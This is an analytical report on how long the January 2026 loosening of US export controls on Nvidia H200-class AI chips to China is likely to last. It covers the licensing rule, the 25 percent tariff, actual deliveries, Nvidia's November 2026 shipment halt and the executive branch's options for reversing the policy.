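# How long looser US chip export policy toward China is likely to last, through 2030

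## What the loosened policy permits and what would count as its reversal

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips that companies use to build large artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened the restrictions for one class of chip, the best known of which is the H200, made by the American company Nvidia. Until then, officials by default refused requests to ship such chips to China. Now they judge each request on its merits. How long this policy lasts matters for any forecast of Chinese AI for the rest of the decade, because the supply of advanced chips strongly affects how large a system a Chinese company can build. The answer also depends on what "lasting" means, because by early December 2026 the permission was still in force but Nvidia had stopped shipping.

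### Why chips limit a training run

A modern AI model is a program that contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To set them, a training run uses chips to process a very large body of text in small fragments, called tokens. The chips predict each token from the ones before it, measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. Engineers express the size of a run as its total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

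An H200 performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Real training runs fall short of that peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the chips sustain 40 percent of it, one H200 would need about 9,600 years to train this model, 10,000 would need almost a year, and 39,000 would need 90 days. Money, electricity and skilled staff also limit training, but Washington has the most direct control over chips because the leading designs come from American companies.

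The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules and issues licences, exercises this hold. BIS widened the original controls after a year in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), where it said the controls were meant to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance efforts. It also argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons. The first controls cut off chips such as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

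To decide which chips fall under the controls, BIS needs a number for a chip's power. It uses total processing performance (TPP): trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The bit length is in the formula because a chip typically does about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, and the multiplication evens that out. For the H200, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A footnote in the datasheet from Nvidia (2023) explains that this figure is "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the headline rate. The ordinary rate is half as high, about 989 trillion, so:

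989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Halving the 8-bit rate in the same way gives the same result. Without halving, the result is about 31,700, which is double the true value and well above the limit in the January 2026 rule, even though the rule names the H200 as an example of a chip below that limit.

### Licences and how officials review them

An export licence is the government's permission to ship particular goods to a particular customer. The review policy sets the starting point for officials' decisions on applications. Under the stricter policy, a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is an exceptional reason to approve. Under the looser one, case-by-case review, they start with no presumed outcome. Either policy can in principle lead to approval or refusal.

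The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved a class of chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China, subject to conditions on American supply, security and testing. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads and writes memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, roughly three quarters of each limit. The MI325X from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also qualifies. Below, "H200-level chip" means any chip within these limits. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds them and still faces a presumption of denial.

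The official case for the change is as much commercial as military. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, the agency's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In 2023 the same agency had defended the opposite policy on national security grounds. Both positions rest on officials' judgement, which can change quickly. The administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and, as Becher recounts, let them resume three months later.

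### Five conditions for a delivery

A chip can reach a Chinese data centre only if a US rule allows the sale, BIS issues a licence, Beijing lets the chip in, one company is willing to sell it and another is willing to buy it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other four hold, so a permissive US rule is not enough on its own.

Before January 2026, the US rule was the obstacle to selling Nvidia's H200 in China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months to change the policy, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

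The looser review policy helps only those Chinese companies whose purchases Washington has approved. Reuters reported that Washington had approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also leave new applications unanswered without changing the rule, and outsiders might be slow to notice. BIS explained in 2023 that the law requires it to keep much licensing information confidential unless disclosure serves the national interest. A slowdown would probably show up first in company statements and press leaks.

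In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large imports, The Express Tribune reported. That is enough for fifteen simultaneous training runs of 39,000 chips each. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, so counts of exports to China can include chips that no mainland company can use.

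In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The stock in Hong Kong would be enough to explain it, but that is a guess. Harvey Jones, who chairs Nvidia's board, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", in a Bloomberg report that Deccan Chronicle published as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). His remark could refer to pressure from either the United States or China.

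Nvidia also left China out of its revenue forecast, but this is weaker evidence than Kress's statement that shipments had stopped. In August Nvidia had assumed no revenue from data centre processors in China for the coming quarter, then made the $2.4 billion of sales in that quarter. Kress's statement also covers only Nvidia. AMD has a qualifying chip and could sell where Nvidia does not.

Willing buyers look like the most secure of the five conditions. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s during 2026, and The Express Tribune describes their need for computing power as growing. Demand could still fall, because a 25 percent US tariff applies to the chips as they pass through the United States on their way to China, buyers that rent out computing power must disclose some of their customers to the US government, and Chinese chips may improve. Beijing can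 also discourage buyers directly. Becher mentions official warnings to Chinese companies against buying American chips, which make it hard to tell whether a company that doesn't buy them lacks interest or is following the government's wishes.

A delivery requires all five conditions to hold, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 33 percent of the time. That figure is only illustrative, because the conditions affect one another. A trade bargain between Washington and Beijing could bring both licences and import approvals, and a Chinese import ban gives an American seller good reason to stop selling to China. Still, a forecast based only on the US rule will overstate how many chips arrive.

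### Three outcomes

The policy can be in only one of three states at a time. *Continued access* means that H200-level sales remain open to case-by-case review, or something looser, and that chips reach Chinese buyers in substantial numbers. *Formal reversal* means that a US rule or law again bars H200-level sales to China or presumes their denial. *De facto closure* means that sales remain legally possible but few or no chips arrive. If the United States bars the sales, the outcome is formal reversal, whatever Beijing or Nvidia does.

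Some events that sound like a reversal do not meet the definition. A law against selling Blackwell-class chips would not change the rules for the H200. The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad, which they usually rent, but does not affect direct sales. A Chinese ban on imports would produce de facto closure, not formal reversal. By contrast, a new US limit of, say, 15,000 TPP would count as formal reversal even if BIS presented it as a technical adjustment, because the H200 would no longer qualify.

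"Few" has no exact threshold. For forecasts of large training runs, a few thousand chips a quarter amounts to closure, because the model in the example above requires 39,000. Sales of $2.4 billion in a quarter do not amount to closure, and cases in between require judgement.

Continued access would also be worth less each year. The rule's limits are fixed numbers, and according to its summary, it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026. Nvidia's datasheet for the H200 dates from November 2023. If the rule survives unchanged to the end of 2030, Chinese companies will have permission to buy a seven-year-old design, which they might not much want by then.

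### What "will it last?" can mean

Asking whether the policy will last can mean asking whether access continues without a break through the end of 2030, whether it is open on that date, or what share of the time until then it is open. The answers can differ widely. The table compares them for three hypothetical paths over the 48 months from January 2027 to December 2030.

| Path | Unbroken to the end of 2030? | Open on 31 December 2030? | Share of months open |
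|---|---|---|---|
| Open throughout | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Closed from January 2027, open again from January 2030 | No | Yes | 25% |
| Open until the end of September 2030, then closed | No | No | 94% |

A forecaster who asks only whether access is open at the end of 2030 would count a three-year closure that ended before then as a success, and a three-month closure still in force on that date as a failure. The possibility of reopening raises the chance that access is open on a given day and the expected share of time it is open, but does not raise the chance of unbroken access. The probability of unbroken access is therefore never higher than the probability that access is open at the end of 2030, and the possibility of reopening accounts for much of the gap between them.

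A Chinese company deciding whether to build its software around American chips needs to know about interruptions in sales. For projecting training runs, the share of time that sales are allowed is more useful, but timing also matters. Chips last for years, so a delivery in 2027 still adds to what a company can train in 2029, while one in late 2030 adds almost nothing to what it can train by the end of that year.

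Each question also has two versions, one about the US rule and one about deliveries. The looser rule has been in force without a break since 15 January 2026. Deliveries from Nvidia, the main supplier, have already stopped once, so access to its chips has not been unbroken.

### The position on 6 December 2026

The January rule is in force, and H200-level sales remain open to case-by-case review, but Nvidia is not shipping to China, as Betz (2026) reported on 18 November in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. The rule on remote access took effect the next day. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 3 December Tim Scott,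 who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, for the first time backed a set of chip restrictions that members want in that bill, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The main measure would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, writes Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Congress could use that power to stop H200 sales one licence at a time, without any formal reversal. None of this is law yet. On the definitions above, the present state is de facto closure under an open rule, though the halt is only weeks old.

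## Policy changes and shipments from April 2025 to December 2026

The US has allowed chip sales to China before with few deliveries following. From July 2025 the US government was willing to license sales of Nvidia's H20, but almost none reached China. In the 20 months after April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales to China once and allowed them twice, while Nvidia made large deliveries for at most about four months.

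### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits that BIS set in October 2023. Its TPP is about 2,400, 15 percent of the H200's, but it has more than 80 percent of the H200's memory bandwidth. This makes it poor for training large models but good for running finished ones, because producing text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory.

On 9 April 2025 the US government notified Nvidia, without publishing a rule, that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's filing of 15 April, the government said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

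Nvidia first warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use. The final charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because it found other uses for some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion. AMD, whose MI308 fell under the same requirement, warned of charges of up to $800 million.

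Those figures also provide an estimate of unrestricted Chinese demand. Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in that quarter, three times what it sold in its best quarter under the H200 policy. Some of the early buying was probably stockpiling by companies that expected new controls, so $7.1 billion may overstate normal demand.

The ban lasted three months. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to trade talks over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. He also argued that selling China what he called Nvidia's fourth-best chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The state of the trade talks had changed since April, while the H20 remained just as useful in a supercomputer.

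### The 15 percent share and the missing orders

On 11 August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips in China in exchange for export licences, and said that he had first asked for 20 percent. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for processing a licence application. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the revenue share into effect.

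Nvidia also disclosed that some Chinese customers had received licences but that it had not yet shipped them anything. H20 sales barely recovered after that, reaching about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to a summary of Nvidia's earnings call by the software company VectorShift. Management blamed the lack of large orders on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, reported total revenue of $57 billion for the quarter in Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

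At an assumed price of $12,000 each, $50 million buys about 4,000 H20s, few enough to count as de facto closure. The government's 15 percent share would have been $7.5 million. Washington withdrew its ban after three months, but sales did not recover. A forecast that assumed they would return to earlier levels once the policy reopened would have been badly wrong in 2025.

### From the H20 to the H200

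On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. This went much further than the July decision, because the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and is a capable training chip. The announcement followed Trump's summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. Trump gave national security, American jobs and the American lead in AI as his reasons. He also set a price, writing in a post quoted by the news site ArcaMax that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America".

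By 20 December 2025, the administration was already moving to approve H200 licences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). It did not need a new rule to do this, because the old presumption of denial allowed exceptions. The January 2026 rule then turned the president's decision into general policy and added conditions. For example, a Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, according to a BIS press release quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

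The 25 percent charge took the form of an import tariff. The government can collect it because Nvidia's supplier TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips enter the United States on their way to China. A tariff avoids the most obvious legal objection to the 15 percent share, which is that the Constitution bans taxes on exports. On $2.4 billion of sales, the tariff would bring in about $600 million if customs officials value the chips at their sale price.

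The rule drew immediate opposition from within the president's own party. The same week, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party, Nextgov reported.

### What BIS approved

Most public information about the licences comes from records that Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November 2026 using a power under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS normally keeps such records confidential. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals cover 21 applications and run to 11 May 2026, according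 to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı*.

Anadolu Agency reports the requests and approvals for four buyers. The row for other buyers shows the totals minus those four buyers' figures.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and affiliates | 948,950 | 75,000 | 8% |
| Tencent and affiliates | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
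| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Other buyers | about 2.25 million | about 607,000 | 27% |
| Total | about 3.4 million | about 879,000 | 26% |

BIS approved everything requested for three of these companies, but less than a tenth of what was requested for Alibaba. The reason is not clear from the totals alone. BIS may have refused the rest or still have been considering it in May. Some requests may also overlap, if two sellers applied to supply the same buyer.

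Mast, who published the records, opposes the sales. His committee stresses that Alibaba and Tencent are on the US Department of War's list of Chinese military companies, and that Nvidia proposed to sell through intermediaries that might be fronts for smuggling. Those are a critic's judgements, but the chip counts come from BIS. The counts are out of date and probably too low. In July, a unit of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and two other firms were among the latest to receive approval, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

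### What arrived

The approved chips would be enough for more than twenty simultaneous training runs using 39,000 chips each. Deliveries were far smaller and started late. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals from December 2025, but in May 2026 Nvidia had not yet delivered any H200s to the roughly ten Chinese companies cleared to buy them.

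On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Mast's committee that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China and called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Kessler had a reason to play the number down in front of a hostile committee, but Nvidia's accounts support him. In the quarter that ended on 26 July, the first H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data centre revenue, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. That puts them below $890 million.

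Deliveries then grew. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter that ended on 25 October was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported. A rough conversion gives the number of chips:

- At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips.
- At $20,000 a chip, it buys 120,000.
- Adding the most that Nvidia can have sold in the previous quarter raises the upper figure to about 165,000.

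Nvidia's deliveries to the end of October were therefore between 9 and 19 percent of the chips that BIS had approved by May. This range depends on assumed prices. The true share may be lower because the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, including the H20 as well as the H200, and some of the money may have paid for other server parts. AMD's deliveries would add to the total, since the approvals also cover its chips.

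This estimate fits the Reuters report in AsiaOne that several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. It is much harder to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s said to be waiting in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold all of those for $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000, but at $25,000 each they would be worth $15 billion. Kessler's testimony covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so nearly all of the 600,000 chips would also have had to arrive between mid-July and early November.

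Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stock and not have recorded a sale, or the figure may be too high. If the chips exist, they have already left the United States and could be in Chinese data centres within months if Beijing changed its mind, possibly without any new shipment from Nvidia. If they do not exist, a reopening would start with a much smaller stock of chips.

The administration showed little wish to tighten other controls on China through the summer. In June the Commerce Department was holding off on adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List, a register of companies that American firms can supply only with a licence. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that the department wanted to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's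 senior Democrat, complained at the July hearing that the department had added no Chinese company to its export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. There is little sign that a hardening of policy at BIS held up H200 deliveries in those months.

### Huang's resignation and Nvidia's halt

Huang resigned on 12 November. On 16 November BIS issued its rule on renting chips abroad. Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November, and Mast published the licence records on 19 November.

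Huang had been the main advocate of the sales inside and outside Nvidia. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He resigned amid allegations about his personal relationships, including one with a suspected Chinese spy. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* links those allegations to closer scrutiny of the company's sales to China. Nvidia has ruled out his return as chief executive, according to Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026).

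Kress gave no reason for the halt, so every explanation of it is an inference. Technopolis News links it to Huang's departure and the new export rules, and notes that on the same day Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. The Reuters report in AsiaOne points instead to Beijing, which had restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology.

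The new US rule is the weakest of these explanations because it does not restrict direct sales, though it could still have mattered as a signal of where policy was heading. Mast's disclosure came after the announcement, so it cannot have prompted it, but Nvidia knew what it had asked for and may have expected the records to become public. Huang's departure and Beijing's restrictions both fit the timing, and their effects may have combined. New management under scrutiny would have had little reason to defend a trade that Beijing was already cutting off.

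Giving up the trade also cost Nvidia little. Licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of its total revenue in the October quarter, compared with about 10 percent for H20 sales in the quarter of the April 2025 ban. Nvidia therefore has less to gain from reviving the current sales than it had in 2025, unless it still believes the Chinese market could be worth the $50 billion a year that Huang once estimated.

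If Beijing's restrictions caused the halt, shipments could resume soon after Beijing lifts them. If Nvidia's board decided that the sales had become a political liability, the halt could continue even after the restrictions end. Large sales of AMD's MI325X to China over the next few quarters would suggest, though not prove, that Nvidia's own decision is the obstacle.

### Counting the changes

An estimate of how often the policy changes needs a rule for what counts as a change. The table below uses two kinds:

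- A *formal* change is a US government decision to allow or stop sales of a class of AI chip to China. It dates from the day the government told the company or the public, even if the paperwork came later.
- A *de facto* change is a start or stop in substantial deliveries by Nvidia while US policy stays the same.

An announcement and the rule that implements it count as one change. The table also lists changes that affect only the price of access or only rentals, but these do not count. Nvidia reports sales by quarter, so the restart of deliveries is dated to 27 July 2026, the first day of the quarter in which deliveries became large. The actual restart may be some weeks later.

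By this rule, there were three formal changes, one that restricted sales and two that allowed them, and two de facto changes, one in each direction. From 9 April 2025 to 6 December 2026, US policy allowed sales of at least one of the two Nvidia chips 84 percent of the time, but Nvidia made substantial deliveries during about 19 percent of that period.

The number of policy changes depends heavily on what counts as one. Counting only published rules gives a single change, the opening of January 2026, and no closings. That count makes the policy look much more stable than it was for Nvidia in April 2025, when a government notice was enough to stop its sales. All three formal changes came from one administration within eight months, so they are weak evidence about how a different president would act.

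| Date | Change | Direction | Made by | Type | How long the previous state had lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Closing | US government | Formal; deliveries stopped too | About 17 months, since the 2023 limits took effect |
| 14 July 2025 | Promise of licences for the H20 | Opening | US government | Formal | 3 months |
| 11 August 2025 | 15 percent revenue share | Price only | Trump | Not counted | – |
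| 8 December 2025 | H200 sales to approved customers | Opening | Trump | Formal | About 38 months, since the first controls of October 2022 |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review | Carries out the December decision | BIS | Not counted | – |
| About 27 July 2026 | Substantial H200 deliveries begin | Opening | Nvidia | De facto | Nearly 16 months, since the H20 ban |
| 16 November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad | Closing, for rentals only | BIS | Not counted | – |
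| 17 November 2026 | Halt to licensed Hopper shipments | Closing | Nvidia | De facto | Less than 4 months |

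## The January 2026 licensing rule and how the executive branch can undo it

President Trump allowed H200 sales to China without asking Congress, and he or a successor could stop them the same way, in some cases within a day. The January 2026 licensing rule gives officials many grounds for refusing a sale, and companies have few legal ways to challenge a refusal.

### Which chips qualify

The table compares the makers' published specifications for five chips with the two limits set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The last column shows which chips the 25 percent tariff covers.

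| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Within the limits? | Tariff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Limit in the rule* | *below 21,000* | *below 6,500* | | |
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No | No |

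The B200 exceeds the TPP limit by about 70 percent, so a small increase in the limit would not make it eligible. AMD's MI325X is under the limit by less than half a percent, which suggests that BIS set the limit to include it. Lowering the limit to 20,000 would exclude the MI325X and leave the H200 eligible.

The rule's summary covers only chips already on sale in January 2026, but the amended regulations contain no such date. They instead use a test based only on how many of the chips the seller has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia designed a new chip just under the limits, BIS would have to decide whether to follow the summary or the regulations.

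### From application to licence

A seller applies through BIS's online system and certifies that the sale meets a list of conditions. One condition caps a company's exports of a chip to China and Macau at half of what it has shipped of the same chip to users in the United States since the chip went on sale. To sell all 3.4 million chips they requested, Nvidia and AMD would need to sell 6.8 million H200s and MI325Xs in the United States. The cap will probably grow slowly because American customers are moving to newer chips.

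The seller must also show that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The capacity condition is hard to meet while AI chips are scarce. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips with closely related versions of the same process, so an official who wanted to refuse an application could argue that almost every new H200 displaces a Blackwell chip. That argument would not apply to H200s already in stock.

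The chips also cannot go to a military user or to a company on the Entity List. BIS evidently does not treat the Pentagon's separate list of companies with ties to the Chinese military as a bar. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on that list and received approvals, according to Huamani and Rugaber (2026), in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*.

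The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and protects its buildings. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must name the intended renters from China and several other countries, including Russia and Iran. The seller must also confirm that, unless BIS agrees, the buyer will not share the weights (trained parameters) of models trained on the chips with anyone the application did not name. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download, as Alibaba has often done with its Qwen models. It is unclear whether BIS reads the rule that way, but publication could give officials a reason to revoke a licence.

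BIS does not decide alone. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any application, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives each stage a deadline:

- BIS has 9 days to decide or to refer the application to other departments.
- Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. Silence counts as no objection.
- If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee has 14 days to decide.
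- A losing department has 5 days to appeal to a more senior committee, which votes within 11 days.
- It then has 5 days to appeal to a cabinet-level board, which also votes within 11 days.
- It has 5 more days to appeal to the president.

These periods add up to 90 days, the legal limit for settling an application or sending it to the president. The Pentagon could therefore hold up an H200 licence for three months and force Trump to decide personally, but it could not block the licence by itself. An application can also take longer than 90 days, because the clock stops while BIS waits for answers from the applicant, checks the buyer or seeks assurances from a foreign government.

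BIS can attach conditions to a licence or approve fewer chips than the seller requested. According to Huamani and Rugaber, Nvidia and AMD requested 3.4 million chips in 21 applications, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, so it seems to have cut quantities as well as rejecting some sales. Licences normally last four years, so those issued between December 2025 and May 2026 will expire between December 2029 and May 2030 unless BIS set shorter terms.

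### How the government collects the tariff

Nothing about the trade itself requires chips made in Taiwan to cross the Pacific before going to China. The licensing rule supplies the reason. It offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, while direct shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes. A legal sale therefore takes three steps:

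1. Nvidia brings the chips into the United States, where customs officials charge 25 percent of their value.
2. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips match the application.
3. Nvidia exports the chips to the buyer named in the licence.

The tariff on a chip worth $25,000 is $6,250. Trump imposed it through a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026), which took effect on the same day as the licensing rule. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, but the proclamation forbids such refunds. Testing the chips in a foreign-trade zone would probably not avoid the tariff either, because customs law places these zones outside US customs territory for tariff purposes, and the licensing rule requires laboratories to work inside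 that territory.

The tariff covers only two narrow performance bands defined in a White House annex, one around the H200 and the other around the MI325X. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt. The H20 falls outside both bands, so Nvidia would owe nothing on it under this proclamation. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales may include some H20s, so the tariff probably raised no more than $600 million on those sales.

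The president can change the tariff rate without amending the licensing rule. A much higher tariff could make H200s too expensive for Chinese buyers while leaving sales legal.

### Whether the tariff is legal

Critics can raise the same two objections to the tariff as to the 15 percent share of 2025. The Constitution bans export taxes, and the Export Control Reform Act bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The administration relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. On this view, the 25 percent is an ordinary import duty, even though the goods later leave the country.

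The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains why a court might disagree. The chips would probably not enter the United States if the licensing rule did not require testing there. Chips that stay in the country are largely exempt from the duty, so it may fall only on exports. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exported goods because they burdened exporting, even though they did not fall on the goods themselves. The timing also looks bad for the administration, because Trump announced the 25 percent charge on 8 December 2025, two weeks before the commerce secretary sent him the report that the proclamation cites as its justification.

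Supporters can point out that the duty might apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making chips in the United States for export. They also have precedent for using Section 232 to raise money, since the Supreme Court upheld licence fees on imports under that law in 1976. In February 2026 the Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not authorise tariffs, but contrasted that law with Section 232, which does.

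No court appears to have interpreted the ban on licence fees. Its wording may help the administration, because companies pay only when they import the chips and owe nothing if their application fails. That looks more like a charge for using a licence than for applying for one. The constitutional objection is harder to answer, because the chips are imported only to be re-exported.

Even a strong legal objection to the tariff needs someone to bring it to court, and Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing their licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware over the arrangement in January 2026, but they asked for company records, not for the tariff to be cancelled. A successful challenge to the tariff would leave the licensing rule in place, since BIS issued it separately. Sales would become cheaper, but the government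 would lose its share of them and perhaps some of its interest in approving them.

### The arguments for and against H200 sales

Trump's public case for the policy is largely economic. He said it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Selling a chip made in Taiwan does not obviously benefit US manufacturing, though the export revenue could pay for research at Nvidia and AMD.

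The security argument, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made for the H20, is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That would also leave less business for Chinese chipmakers. In the rule, BIS also says its conditions will keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Huamani and Rugaber reported that a BIS spokesperson defended the policy in November by stressing its security requirements.

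Critics doubt that the conditions can keep the chips away from the Chinese military. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that AI is blurring the line between civilian and military models, and notes that the Pentagon has contracts worth $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If the Chinese military also buys from commercial AI companies, proving that a chip buyer is civilian does not show that the military won't use its models.

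Enforcement is another weakness. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that BIS has limited resources and no legal jurisdiction in China. The American laboratory can confirm what a chip does before export but not who uses it a year later, so BIS would depend heavily on what sellers and buyers report.

Much of this dispute depends on whether H200s replace Chinese chips or add to them. If a Chinese company buys H200s instead of Huawei chips, Huawei loses revenue and experience, as the administration wants. If the company buys every Huawei chip it can get and H200s as well, China gains computing power and Huawei loses nothing. The second case seems more likely while Chinese demand exceeds supply and Beijing limits imports to protect its own chipmakers. That supports the critics' case, although the import limits also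 reduce the number of H200s that reach China.

Neither side's case is likely to settle the policy for good. An official who gives more weight to military risk could reverse it without new evidence, and would have several ways to do so.

### Four ways to close access without Congress

The table starts with the quickest method. All four rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

| Method | Basis in the Act | Notice required | What it can stop | Example |
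|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or return applications | Section 1756, on licensing procedure | None for a delay; written notice of a planned refusal | New sales | H20 licences, July to August 2025 |
| Send a letter requiring a licence | Section 1754, on powers to control exports | The letter itself | Sales that need no licence yet | Nvidia's A100 and H100, August 2022 |
| Suspend or revoke licences | Sections 1754 and 1756, through BIS's regulations | None | Sales that BIS has already approved | Intel's and Qualcomm's sales to Huawei, May 2024 |
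| Publish a new rule | Sections 1754 and 1762, on rule-making | Advance notice to two committees of Congress, then publication | New applications, and existing licences if BIS also revokes them | The January 2026 rule |

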